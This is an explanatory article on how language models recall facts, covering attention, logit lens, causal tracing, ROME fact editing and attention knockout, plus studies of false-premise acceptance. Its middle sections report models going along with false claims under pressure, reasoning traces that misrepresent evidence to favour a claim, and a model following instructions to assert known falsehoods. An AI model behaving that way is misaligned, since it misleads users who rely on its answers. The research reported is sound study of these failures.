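# How attention and token positions shape factual recall, false-premise answers and hallucinations in language models

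## How a language model answers a factual question

A language model is a program that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models, and people often ask them for information. Some of the answers are wrong, and the wrong ones tend to read just like the right ones. Over the past few years, researchers have examined the inner workings of models to find out which words of the prompt a factual answer depends on, at what depth of the network, and through which components. They have since used the same methods to study wrong answers, including answers that go along with a mistake in the question. To follow these experiments, readers need some knowledge of what happens between prompt and answer, and a single example can explain most of it.

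### One prompt, step by step

*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) uses the prompt "Beats Music is owned by", which a model should continue with "Apple". The fact consists of a subject (Beats Music), a relation (is owned by) and an object (Apple).

The model first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019 that much of this research uses, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Common words are usually one token, while rarer names are split into several. For example, the name of the sprinter Pietro Mennea becomes "Piet", "ro", "Men", "nea". This section treats each word of the Beats Music prompt as one token for simplicity, so the prompt has five positions.

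At each position the model keeps one vector, a list of numbers (1,600 of them in the largest GPT-2). The vector starts out as the token's embedding, a list that the model learned for that token during training. It then passes through a stack of layers, 48 in the largest GPT-2, and each layer adds something to it. The vector at position $i$ after layer $\ell$ is the hidden state $x_i^{\ell}$, and leaving aside some rescaling, the rule is

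$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

where $a_i^{\ell}$ comes from the layer's attention sublayer and $m_i^{\ell}$ from its MLP sublayer (short for multilayer perceptron, a small conventional neural network). Because layers only ever add, the final hidden state is the embedding plus a long sum of contributions. A researcher can take one term out of the sum and see what changes.

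The MLP sublayer processes each position separately, so its computation at "by" doesn't use the vector at "Music". At each position, it multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix.

Attention connects the positions. Each attention sublayer contains a number of heads, and each head computes three shorter vectors from every hidden state: a query, a key and a value. To update position $r$, the head compares the query at $r$ with the key at every position $c$ and turns the resulting scores into attention weights:

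$$\alpha_{rc} = \frac{\exp(s_{rc})}{\sum_{c'} \exp(s_{rc'})}, \qquad s_{rc} = \frac{q_r \cdot k_c}{\sqrt{d}} + M_{rc}$$

Here $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors. The formula on the left is the softmax, which turns any list of scores into positive weights that add up to 1. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The head then averages the value vectors using these weights, multiplies the average by one more matrix, and adds the result to the hidden state at $r$. A large weight therefore shows where a head draws from, but not whether what it copied affected the answer.

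The term $M_{rc}$ is a mask that equals zero when $c$ is at or before $r$ and minus infinity when $c$ comes later. Since the exponential of minus infinity is zero, later positions get no weight. Models that use this mask throughout are called decoder-only transformers, and they include nearly all current chat models.

Two things follow for the Beats Music prompt. The hidden state at "Beats" cannot depend on "Music", so "Music", the last subject token, is the first position where the model can have processed the whole name. That state cannot depend on "is owned by" either. Whatever the model gathers about the company at "Music", it gathers before the question has arrived, and it would gather the same things for "Beats Music was founded in". (With the order reversed, as in "The owner of Beats Music is", the relation does come early enough.)

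The model predicts the next token at "by", the answer position. It multiplies the final hidden state there by an unembedding matrix, which gives one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary, and a softmax turns these scores into probabilities. For "Apple" to get the highest probability, information about Beats Music has to reach "by". Attention is the only component that moves information between positions, as Geva and colleagues stress, so this information must pass through attention heads, either in one step or by way of "is" and "owned". This is why the experiments focus on particular positions and the information that moves between them.

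To produce a longer answer, the model appends the chosen token to the text and predicts again, with one more position to attend to. Reasoning models generate a long stretch of working text before they answer, and each token in it adds a position that later ones can attend to.

### Reading a hidden state and changing it

A list of 1,600 numbers tells a human nothing. One cheap way to get something readable out of it is the logit lens, which the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020 in the post *interpreting GPT*. The idea is to take a hidden state $z$ from the middle of the network and treat it as if it were the last one, multiplying it by the unembedding matrix $W_U$ straight away:

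$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(z\,W_U)$$

The result is a probability for every token in the vocabulary. When the lens is applied to each layer of GPT-2, it often shows the prediction developing gradually. After "model with 175", the top token partway through the layers was "million", but the final prediction was a comma. The correct continuation was "billion". After "an aut", the prediction changed from "oreceptor" in an intermediate layer to "oregressive" in later layers. In another test, the model had to repeat the word "plasma" from earlier in the prompt, and the word became the top prediction only in the very last layers.

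It is a little surprising that the logit lens works at all, because a network could rotate its vectors at every layer and still compute the same answers, and the lens would then return gibberish. The additive update makes this less likely, since each layer adds to what is already there, but doesn't rule it out. According to *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023), the logit lens fails to produce plausible predictions for some models, including BLOOM and GPT-Neo. Nostalgebraist also warned that hidden states probably hold information that no list of output tokens would reveal. If "Apple" ranks low at some layer, the fact may be missing there, or it may be present in a form that the unembedding matrix cannot decode.

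The lens has a deeper limitation, which is that it only observes. "Apple" could show up clearly in a hidden state that plays no part in producing the answer. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of such methods, accordingly class projection onto the vocabulary as correlational evidence and reserve their highest rating for methods that intervene. An intervention changes one internal value, leaves the rest of the model to run as usual, and measures what happens to some output $F$, typically the probability of the correct answer:

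$$\Delta F = F(\text{value replaced}) - F(\text{value untouched})$$

Activation patching replaces a hidden state in one run of a model with a state saved from another run. Suppose a researcher runs a model on "YouTube is owned by" and saves the hidden state at the last subject token after some layer. She then runs "Beats Music is owned by" and overwrites the corresponding state at "Music" with the saved one. If the model now answers "Google", that one vector contained enough information about the subject to determine the answer. Causal tracing is a variant that scrambles the subject and then restores one state at a time. Ablation removes a component's output by setting it to zero or to an average over many prompts. Attention knockout similarly blocks attention between two positions.

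Interventions have their own problems. Setting a component's output to zero can put the network in a state that never arises in normal use, and the answer may then get worse for reasons unrelated to what the component normally does. Removing a component may also change nothing because another one does the same job. The size of an effect depends on how it is measured. If the probability of "Apple" falls from 0.6 to 0.2, that is a drop of 40 percentage points or of two thirds, and researchers report it both ways. Each intervention normally takes its own run of the model, and researchers need access to the internals, so most of this work uses fairly small models with public weights.

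### Not knowing a fact and accepting its contradiction

A hallucination, as the term is used here, is a fluent answer that is factually wrong or unsupported. Hallucinations can have quite different origins. For example, Einstein won the physics Nobel for 1921. A model that answers 1925 when asked for the year has failed to produce the fact. The question "Why did Einstein win the physics Nobel in 1920?" is a false-premise question, which takes a false statement for granted (linguists call the statement a false presupposition). A model that always answers 1921 to the direct question may still respond to this one by explaining the photoelectric effect and the prize of 1920. This error is premise acceptance, in which the model answers as if the false statement were true, although it can produce the correct fact when asked directly.

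"Knowing" here means only that the model reliably answers the direct question correctly. Without asking that question, we can't tell the second kind of failure from the first, because a model that can't give the correct year would also fail to correct 1920.

Lachenmaier, Sieker and Zarrieß (2025), in *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know*, ran the check on German party politics, using the parties' published positions on 38 policy statements. They asked three models direct questions about whether a party did or did not hold a position, and loaded questions such as whether voters had found out that the party held a position it rejects. OpenAI's GPT-4o answered 76.5% of the direct questions correctly but rejected only 38.1% of the false premises. It accepted 41.4%, and the remaining answers were too vague to classify.

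Part of that gap is due to ignorance, so it is more informative to look at the facts that GPT-4o got right in all six direct tries. For these facts, it rejected the false premise all three times for only about 53% of the loaded questions. Knowledge still helped, since with weaker knowledge the most common result was acceptance all three times. GPT-4o also did much better on direct questions whose correct answer was yes (89.5%) than on those whose answer was no (63.6%). The paper compares this to the human habit of avoiding open disagreement. The data show a tendency to agree, but the answers alone are not enough to determine what inside the model produces it.

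Whether a model accepts a false premise depends heavily on how plausible the premise is. In a companion study, *LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High*, Sieker, Lachenmaier and Zarrieß (2025) tested premises that placed politicians at a rival party's conference, which should seem odd to any informed reader. GPT-4o rejected 84% of these premises, while two smaller models, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, rejected about 16% and 2%. GPT-4o accepted the premise 18% of the time when the politician did something ordinary there, such as giving a speech, but under 2% of the time for unlikely activities such as karaoke. A Nobel date that is off by one year seems closer in plausibility to the speech than to the karaoke.

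Rates like these also depend on how researchers score the responses. These two studies have a middle category for vague answers, but *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026) scores every response as either challenging the premise in some way or continuing as if it were true.

There is a worse trap in testing only false premises, because a model that objected to everything would get full marks. Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026), in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, found something close to this. They gave models individual presuppositions from questions about cancer and asked whether each was true. Without reference texts, Qwen2.5-7B correctly rejected 96% of the false ones but accepted only 15.5% of the true ones. Across their tests, methods that caught more false premises generally did worse on ordinary questions. The balance matters because most questions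 are ordinary: in a sample of 100 real chat questions the authors counted about 13% with a false premise. (With so small a sample, anything from roughly 8% to 21% would be compatible with that count.)

### False premises and reasoning models

*Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi, 2026) tests whether models that reason before answering notice false premises. It uses about 13,000 claims on health, science and general knowledge, some true, some false and a few mixed. Each claim is phrased in five ways that assume its truth with increasing strength. For the false claim that the Great Sphinx stands east of the Nile, the user first asks neutrally whether it is true. In the second version the user mentions having heard it, and in the third the user calls it widely accepted and asks for further evidence. In the fourth the user requests an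 article or report confirming the claim, and in the fifth the user demands one.

The table gives accuracy on only the false claims, with and without reasoning. An answer counts as accurate only if it disagrees with the claim.

| Model | Neutral question | Claim presented as accepted | Demand for a supporting text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 72.7% / 78.8% | 47.9% / 63.4% | 15.5% / 29.6% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 74.7% / 80.0% | 61.7% / 69.5% | 36.5% / 55.2% |
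| Qwen 3 32B | 73.2% / 78.9% | 65.1% / 67.9% | 46.5% / 52.9% |
| GPT-5 Mini (minimal / medium reasoning) | 79.2% / 79.2% | 63.2% / 66.7% | 54.3% / 63.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79.7% / 84.7% | 74.7% / 74.5% | 57.2% / 60.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.9% / 84.0% | 74.6% / 76.4% | 45.3% / 58.8% |

Reasoning usually improves accuracy, sometimes a good deal, but every model still becomes less accurate as the wording gets stronger. One exception was Gemini 2.5 Flash when users politely requested an article: its accuracy on false claims was 73.6% without reasoning and 68.1% with it. Averaged over all five levels of wording strength, the reasoning versions failed to challenge between 26% and 42% of false claims.

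Wording a question as a demand raises accuracy on true claims and lowers it on false ones. For Qwen 3 8B with reasoning, accuracy on true claims rises from 57.5% on neutral questions to 81.5% on demands, while accuracy on false claims falls from 80.0% to 55.2%. The model agrees more readily when the question is a demand, whether or not the claim is true, so its accuracy across all claims barely changes, from 68.2% to 67.3%.

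The right-hand column probably overstates how often models accept a false premise. A demand for a report confirming a claim is an instruction, and a model might comply without accepting the claim. The middle column is closer to an ordinary false-premise question. Comparing it with the neutral column suggests that the premise accounts for roughly 8 points of the failure rate for Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning and 15 for GPT-OSS. The reasoning versions miss 15% to 21% of false claims even on neutral questions, and those misses must have other causes, including ignorance. Neutral answers count as failures in every column, so not every miss is an endorsement.

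GPT-OSS 20B did the scoring and was also one of the models tested. This is probably less of a problem than it sounds, because its verdicts matched those of human annotators well (an F1 score of 0.93, where 1 is perfect) and largely matched those of a judge from another model family.

Sathyanathan and colleagues also read 240 responses in which GPT-OSS 20B or Qwen 3 32B had supported a false claim after reasoning about it. In 57% of them, the working text contained expressions of uncertainty. In most of those uncertain cases, the model made a small factual error while assembling evidence, and later steps built on it. In 43% of the responses, the model selected, omitted or misrepresented evidence to favour the claim. These findings fit the architecture, since later positions can attend to a false statement in the working text, but reading the text cannot prove that this is the cause.

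The tests ran in December 2025 and January 2026, and newer models do better on some measures. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a set of notes on Anthropic's April 2026 report about Claude Mythos Preview, gives that model an honesty rate of 80.0% on false premises. In June, Anthropic said that Claude Sonnet 5 was markedly better than its predecessor on hallucination and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). However, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, from September, reports that on factual questions without access to sources, the model declines to answer less often than Mythos 5 and gives both more correct and more incorrect answers. It is also more likely than other recent Claude models to follow an operator's instructions to assert something it knows to be false, if the falsehood seems fairly harmless.

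## Causal tracing: where a correct fact can be restored

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced causal tracing to find where a language model stores facts. Much of the later work on factual recall builds on this experiment or challenges it.

### Three runs of the same prompt

Given the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", the model should predict "Seattle". In the clean run, the researchers feed in the unchanged prompt and save the hidden state at every position after every layer. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens before the first layer. The noise has a standard deviation three times that of the embeddings, which removes most of the information about the subject but leaves the embeddings of "is in downtown" intact. "Seattle" becomes much less likely. The third run also starts from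 noisy embeddings, but the researchers overwrite the hidden state at one position and one layer with the one saved from the clean run. The remaining computation runs as usual.

With $P(o)$ for the probability of the correct object, the total effect (TE) is what the noise destroys, and the indirect effect (IE) of the hidden state at position $i$ after layer $\ell$ is what restoring that state recovers:

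$$\mathrm{TE} = P_{\text{clean}}(o) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(o), \qquad \mathrm{IE}(i,\ell) = P_{\text{restored}\,(i,\ell)}(o) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(o)$$

Suppose "Seattle" has a probability of 0.60 in the clean run, 0.10 in the corrupted run, and 0.35 after one hidden state is restored to its clean value. The total effect is 0.50 and the indirect effect is 0.25, so restoring that state recovers half of the lost probability. GPT-2 splits "Needle" into "Need" and "le", so this prompt has seven tokens. With 48 layers, there are 336 hidden states to restore. Meng and colleagues repeated the process with ten different draws of noise for each prompt.

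The indirect effects of individual states can add up to far more than the total effect, because information passes through many states in succession on its way to the answer, and restoring any one of them may bring it back. Restoring the last hidden state at the answer position always recovers the full effect, because the model computes its prediction from that state.

### Two sites in GPT-2 XL

The main experiment used GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, with 1.5 billion parameters, and 1,000 facts that the model already completed correctly. On average, the correct object had a probability of 27.0% in the clean run and about 8.5% in the corrupted run. The paper reports this average drop, called the total effect, as 18.6 percentage points. Other researchers have since traced wrong answers too.

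Restoring hidden states had large effects in two regions. One was the answer position in the last layers, which is no surprise. The other was the last subject token in the middle layers. There, restoring the single hidden state after layer 15 recovered 8.7 points on average, or nearly half of the total effect. (An appendix to the paper gives a score that would make this about 6.5 points, with the peak in the same place.)

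To see which components were responsible, the researchers then restored the outputs of only the MLP sublayers or only the attention sublayers. Restoring one sublayer at a time had almost no effect, so they restored ten neighbouring layers together. At the last subject token, the MLP effect peaked at 6.6 points, while the attention effect peaked at 1.6. At the answer position, attention mattered more. Restoring ten attention sublayers around layer 32 raised the probability of the correct answer to 16.5%, about 8 points above the corrupted run.

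The causal mask partly explains why the last subject token matters, since "le" is the first position with access to the whole name. The effect weakens again in the upper layers, probably because attention from the answer position has already read the noisy version.

Meng and colleagues tested whether the effects were concentrated at the last subject token only because it was also the last noisy one. When they added noise to the following token as well, the effects became somewhat smaller but remained concentrated at the last subject token.

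Some cases differ from the averages. When GPT-2 XL predicted where Mitsubishi Electric has its headquarters, the decisive states were at "Mitsubishi", and "Electric" hardly mattered. For the maker of Windows Media Player, they were at "Windows". For the place where Madame de Montesson died, they were mainly at "Madame", so the prediction may have been a guess based on the French title. In another low-confidence case, no part of the subject's name was decisive, and the model seemed to infer from the word "performing" that the person played the piano.

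Another experiment supports the role of the MLPs. The researchers restored a clean state at the last subject token but held the MLP outputs at that position at their corrupted values. Restoring the state then no longer helped in the lowest layers, though it helped about as much as before in higher layers. This suggests that the early states matter because later MLPs process them, and that this processing is complete by the higher layers. Holding attention outputs at their corrupted values produced no similar contrast.

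From these results, Meng and colleagues proposed that middle-layer MLPs store facts. In their account, these MLPs take in a representation of the subject at its last token and add what the model has memorised about it, and attention in higher layers then copies the result to the answer position. Later experiments tested this route by blocking it. Meng and colleagues also conjectured that any of the middle layers could store a given fact equally well.

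### Is the fact stored where the answer comes back?

Restoring an answer at some layer doesn't by itself show that the layer stores the fact. Meng and colleagues therefore tried to change facts by changing weights, with a method they called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). It treats the second matrix $W$ of one MLP sublayer as a memory that maps keys to values. The key $k_*$ is the vector that reaches this matrix at the last subject token (it has nothing to do with the keys in attention). The value $v_*$ is an output that makes the model give the new answer, which the researchers find by optimisation. They then replace $W$ with

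$$\hat{W} = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

Multiplying both sides by $k_*$ reduces the fraction to $v_* - Wk_*$, so $\hat{W}k_* = v_*$, as intended. The matrix $C$ describes the keys that occur in ordinary Wikipedia text and is meant to limit interference with other memories.

In a test with 7,500 false facts in GPT-2 XL, the edits made the new object more likely than the true one for practically all of the edited prompts and for 96.4% of paraphrases. For similar subjects that the edits should not have affected, the true object was still more likely in 75.4% of cases, compared with 78.1% before editing. Edits worked best at the last subject token in the middle layers, and they carried over to paraphrases best at layer 18. On average, the best place to edit matched the place found by tracing, which looked like good evidence that the facts were stored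 there.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked whether the match held for individual facts. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, completed correctly, and edited each fact at nine different layers. For many facts, the tracing effect peaked well outside the layers that editing methods usually target. If tracing finds where a fact is stored, an edit at a given layer should work better for facts with a large tracing effect there. At layer 6, the default for ROME in this model, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

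These percentages slightly overstate the result. ROME scored above 96% on average at every tested layer except the last, so most of the variance is presumably the gap between the last layer and the others, which leaves little for tracing to explain. But the conclusion also rests on tests that Hase and colleagues ran with other editing methods and other tasks, including erasing a fact, where knowing its location should help. In these tests the layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 points. Tracing did best when the task was to force the correct answer out of a noisy subject, which is nearly the same as the tracing experiment.

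Hase and colleagues conclude that causal tracing still shows where a model carries information about a fact while processing a prompt, but this need not be where the fact is stored or where an edit works best. Because layers add to the hidden state rather than replace it, restoring the state after layer 15 brings back everything added up to that point, whichever layers supplied the useful part. An edit can add a vector large enough to override what other layers contribute, so a successful edit doesn't show that the old fact was stored in the edited layer.

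Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026) give a possible example of overriding in *KnowledgeDebugger*, a paper on a software tool for such experiments. They applied the logit lens to GPT-2 XL for the prompt "Elon Musk was born in". In the original model, "South" became the top token at layer 42. After a ROME edit at layer 17 that changed his birthplace to Germany, "Germany" was already the top token at layer 24. The edited model gives the intended answer, but that answer emerges much earlier than the original did, which one would not expect if the edit had simply swapped one stored fact for another.

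The edited layer may also matter for reasons unrelated to the fact. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) found that in a small model with the GPT-2 architecture, a vector written before the second layer keeps only about a tenth of its direction by the end of the network, while one written in the last third keeps up to eight tenths.

Benz and colleagues also traced the same fact under different wordings, again in GPT-2 XL. The peak for the Eiffel Tower's location moved with each one:

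| Prompt (answer: Paris) | Traced layer |
|---|---|
| You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of | 12 |
| The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of | 16 |
| The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in | 20 |

Two wordings of the Space Needle prompt gave layers 18 and 14, but Benz and colleagues note that the layers tend to fall in a similar region of the model. These are a handful of examples from a demonstration.

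Still, two of the Eiffel Tower prompts allow a useful comparison because both begin with "The Eiffel Tower". The causal mask makes the clean hidden states at those words identical in both prompts, along with anything the model has retrieved there. Yet the traced layers are four apart, which must be due to how the model uses the subject's states later in the prompt or to the randomness of the noise. The traced layer therefore depends on the whole prompt and the tracing procedure, and can't be taken as the location of a fact.

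### How the method shapes the map

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, varied the procedure. Their main alternative to noise was to swap the subject for a similar one with the same number of tokens, for example changing "The Eiffel Tower is in" to "The Colosseum is in". The corrupted run then uses a normal sentence with its own answer (Rome), and they test which restored values bring back "Paris".

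They tested 145 pairs of such prompts on GPT-2 XL, restoring the outputs of five neighbouring MLP sublayers at the last subject token. The effect peaked clearly around layer 16 with noise, as Meng and colleagues had found, but the peak was hardly noticeable with swapped subjects. Across different window sizes, the highest effect was two to five times as large with noise as with swapping.

Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disrupts more than the model's knowledge of the subject, because it produces embeddings that never occurred in training. Their evidence comes from another task, in which GPT-2 small is told that John and Mary went to the office and has to name Mary as the person John gave a book to. Certain attention heads copy the name, and they normally put 0.58 of their attention on "Mary". When the researchers swapped a name, these heads worked as usual, except that the two names traded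 places. When the researchers added noise instead, the heads divided their attention almost evenly between the two names, 0.26 to 0.21.

As Zhang and Nanda note, this doesn't make the noise results illusory. In some arithmetic tasks, swapping gave the sharper peak. Swapping also leaves less to restore. The Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum are both famous landmarks in European capitals, so a restored state only has to supply what distinguishes them, whereas noise removes nearly everything about the subject. This may explain some of the difference between the two maps.

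The choice of metric also affects how important a state looks. An alternative to the probability of "Paris" is the logit difference, the logit of "Paris" minus that of "Rome". If these were the only two candidates, raising the difference from −4 to −2 would increase the probability of "Paris" from about 2% to 12%, and raising it from −2 to 0 would increase it from 12% to 50%. Both changes raise the logit difference by 2, but a state that causes the second looks far more important when measured by probability.

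This affects the central claim about the last subject token. Zhang and Nanda added up the effects over all layers there and divided them by the effects at the tokens in the middle of the subject's name:

| Corruption | Measured as probability | Measured as logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Noise on the subject | 1.74 | 0.77 |
| Swapped subject | 4.33 | 1.22 |

A value above 1 means the last subject token has a larger effect than the middle tokens. This is true in three of the four cells, but the middle tokens have the larger effect when noise is used with logit difference. The last subject token therefore still looks important, though less exclusively than the original heat maps suggest. Zhang and Nanda recommend swapping subjects and using logit difference where possible.

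Restoring several MLP sublayers at once also has a larger effect than the sum of restoring the same layers singly. At the peak, the joint effect was 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times that sum for windows of three, five and ten sublayers. The layers may do something together that none of them does alone, or a block of clean layers may keep corrupted information from leaking back in. The 6.6 points that Meng and colleagues report for MLPs should therefore be attributed to ten layers acting jointly rather than to the single layer at the centre of the window.

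### What later models reproduce

The same broad pattern appears in other models. Meng and colleagues found similar maps in GPT-J and in GPT-NeoX, which has 20 billion parameters, although attention in the first layers at the last subject token mattered more there than in GPT-2. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) reproduces the averaged heat maps and the experiment with frozen MLPs on Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. In that model, the effects of freezing MLPs and freezing attention differ most in layers 3 to 10.

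Masked diffusion language models offer a harder test of whether the last subject token matters only because it is the first with access to the full name. In training, these models learn to fill in hidden tokens using the words on both sides. They generate text by starting from a row of mask tokens and filling them in over several steps, rather than writing from left to right. They have no causal mask, so every subject token can draw on the whole name and the rest of the question. If early access to the full name is the only reason the last subject token matters, it should not matter more than the others in these models.

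*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Park and Jo, 2026) compared two diffusion models, which have no causal mask, with ordinary models of similar size. It paired LLaDA with Llama-3 and Dream with Qwen2.5, and traced all four by adding noise to the subject. All four had an early site at the last subject token, mainly in the MLPs, and a late site at the answer position, mainly in attention. Dream started from Qwen's weights and could have inherited the pattern, but LLaDA was trained from scratch. So the causal mask can't fully explain the early site, and it isn't clear what else contributes.

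The sites were weaker and more spread out in the diffusion models. Since models differ in confidence, Park and Jo compared facts with similar clean probabilities and measured the share of the lost probability that restoration recovered. At the early site, LLaDA's peak was 18% to 57% as high as Llama's, depending on confidence, and Dream's was 41% to 72% as high as Qwen's. The best layers for editing overlapped with the traced ones but did not match them exactly, so Park and Jo chose which layers to edit by testing them.

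Guo, Mao and Guo (2026), in *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*, traced LLaDA without noise. They replaced the subject with mask tokens, which the model was trained on extensively, and so avoided the main objection to noise. Restoring the subject's states in layers 0 to 8 together recovered 94% of the lost probability. With windows of ten layers, they saw a second peak at the subject in layers 18 to 25. The peak disappeared when they tested one layer at a time, so they concluded that it was the sum of many small, redundant contributions. This finding doesn't count against the late site at the answer position, because the peak was at the subject. No single MLP layer had an effect above about 0.03, on a scale where 1 is full recovery.

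Only the first attention sublayer stood out, with an effect of 0.24. When Guo and colleagues let the subject's tokens attend only to the words that express the relation, 84% of that effect remained, though with a standard error of about 18 points. In LLaDA, the wording of the question thus seems to influence the subject's position before the MLPs retrieve anything. This can't happen in a decoder-only model if the relation comes after the subject. The two kinds of model therefore share a site but compute partly different things there.

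Facts that change over time help show what the early site contains in ordinary models. *PRISM Edit* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) traced 500 dated facts in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, adding noise to the subject in some runs and to the date in others. When the subject was noisy, restoring MLP outputs at the last subject token had its largest effect, 0.549, at layer 4. When the date was noisy, restoring them there had almost no effect. The hidden states at that token were also nearly the same whether the prompt asked about an earlier or a later time, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.97 in layers 4 to 8. Information about the date reached the last token of the prompt separately, through attention. The same subject state therefore has to lead to "Biden" in 2023 and "Trump" in 2025, so the early site holds information about the subject that later layers still have to turn into an answer.

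Huang and colleagues also cut the date's attention route at different depths, in a copy of the model edited to give different answers for different dates. Tracing had shown that information about the date moved most strongly to the last token around layers 10 to 15, but cutting the route in layers 9 to 15 did not reduce the model's consistency across dates. Cutting it in layers 2 to 8 lowered the consistency score from 74.0 to 23.0. Evidently, restoring a value at a layer can bring back the answer even when the model does not depend on that layer. To find the connections the model does depend on, researchers have to leave the subject intact and block attention instead.

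## Attention knockout: how the fact reaches the answer

Geva and colleagues developed attention knockout to find out when information about the subject and the relation reaches the answer position. If blocking attention from "by" to "Music" in certain layers makes "Apple" much less likely, the model was relying on that connection in those layers.

### Blocking a connection

The method uses the mask that already keeps positions from attending to later ones. To stop position $r$ from attending to position $c$, researchers set the mask entry to minus infinity in every head $j$ and every layer $\ell$ of a window:

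$$M_{rc}^{\ell,j} = -\infty$$

Blocking a position sets its weight to zero, and the other weights grow because they must all add up to 1. If a head gives three positions the weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, blocking the first raises the other two to 0.6 and 0.4, so the head copies twice as much from each. A drop in the answer's probability could therefore come from losing the blocked position or from the added weight on the others. Later studies use controls to deal with this. *Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models* (2026) compares each knockout with one that blocks an unrelated word, and *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) blocks other kinds of connections in the same layers.

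Geva and colleagues used 1,209 prompts for GPT-2 XL and 1,199 for GPT-J, all of which the model in question completed correctly. They blocked the answer position from attending to the subject's tokens, to the other tokens before it (which express the relation), or to itself. The windows covered nine of the 48 layers in GPT-2 XL and five of the 28 in GPT-J. The measure was the relative change in the probability of the correct object:

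$$\frac{P_{\text{blocked}}(o) - P(o)}{P(o)}$$

### The relation arrives first, the subject later

Blocking the relation tokens reduced the answer's probability most in earlier layers, by 35% to 45%. Blocking the subject tokens reduced it by up to 60%, in the middle and upper layers. The model needs both kinds of information, so these reductions are not shares of the answer and could add up to more than 100%.

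To see which part of the name mattered, the researchers blocked every subject token except one. GPT-2 XL's prediction usually survived when the last subject token stayed open, but its probability typically fell by 50% to 100% when only the first or second-to-last token did. Causal tracing had identified the same token, but the knockout result doesn't depend on adding noise to the subject.

The 60% figure is probably inflated, because blocking the first token of a prompt does damage whatever that token is. GPT-2 gives the first position a great deal of attention regardless of its content, which makes it an "attention sink". *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) traces this pattern to three interacting parts of the model, including a learned bias in the queries and the way the first MLP sublayer transforms information about position. Blocking a sink may be harmful because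 the remaining attention weights are rescaled. If a head puts 0.8 of its weight on the first token, blocking that token multiplies the weights on all the others by five.

Many of the prompts begin with the subject, so blocking the subject often also blocks the sink at the first position. When Geva and colleagues left the first position unblocked, the largest loss from blocking the subject was about 40% instead of 60%. In layers 5 to 20 of GPT-J, the loss from blocking the relation fell from about 20% to under 5%. Both peaks remained, in the same order, so the evidence for when information moves is stronger than the evidence for the size of the effects.

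The order also held for windows of 1 to 21 layers, except that blocking the relation in a single layer of GPT-2 XL had no noticeable effect. This suggests that several layers transfer information about the relation.

### What a knockout can miss

Blocking attention in layers 20 to 28 can't undo a transfer in layer 15. Geva and colleagues call this leakage, and they block a range of layers partly to limit it. Information can also reach "by" through "is" and "owned", since the experiment blocks only the direct connections from the subject to "by".

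*How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) found that information from a word in the prompt could reach the answer directly or through the tokens in between, and that either route could largely replace the other. A model that processes images and text had to name a letter in an image, and the correct letter depended on a shape named in the prompt. The model gave its answer after a colon. When the researchers blocked the colon from attending to the shape word, the answer stayed the same in 99.7% of cases. When they blocked only the tokens in between from attending to the shape word, it stayed the same in 90.6%. When they blocked all later tokens, including the colon, only 25.3% of answers stayed the same. The first test on its own would therefore have wrongly suggested that the direct connection was unimportant.

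The 40% to 60% loss shows that direct attention to the subject matters in the middle and upper layers, but a small loss elsewhere doesn't rule out that the model used the information.

Geva and colleagues analyzed only correct answers, so their data can't show whether the same transfer happens when a model gets a fact wrong. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) finds that it sometimes does, with a strong flow of information from the subject to the answer position for some of Llama-3-8B's wrong answers.

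### Enrichment: what the model gathers at the subject

The knockouts show when information moves but not what that information is. To find out, Geva and colleagues applied the logit lens to the hidden state at the last subject token. For the composer Ferruccio Busoni, the top tokens in GPT-J included "music", "piano" and "composition". For Sukarno, the first president of Indonesia, the top tokens in GPT-2 XL included "Indonesia" and "Jakarta", but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok".

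They measured this with the attributes rate, the share of the lens's top 50 tokens that appear in a set of tokens taken from Wikipedia for each subject. To build each set, they retrieved 100 paragraphs, kept those that contained the subject's name, and removed common words and word fragments. This left about 1,150 tokens per subject for GPT-2 XL.

At the last subject token, the rate rose through the layers to almost 50%, well above the rates at the other positions Geva and colleagues tested. For GPT-2 XL, the average of the name's token embeddings had a rate of 4.1%, and even the best single token in each name averaged only 19.3%. Most of the related words must therefore come from the layers rather than the embeddings, and Geva and colleagues call this build-up enrichment.

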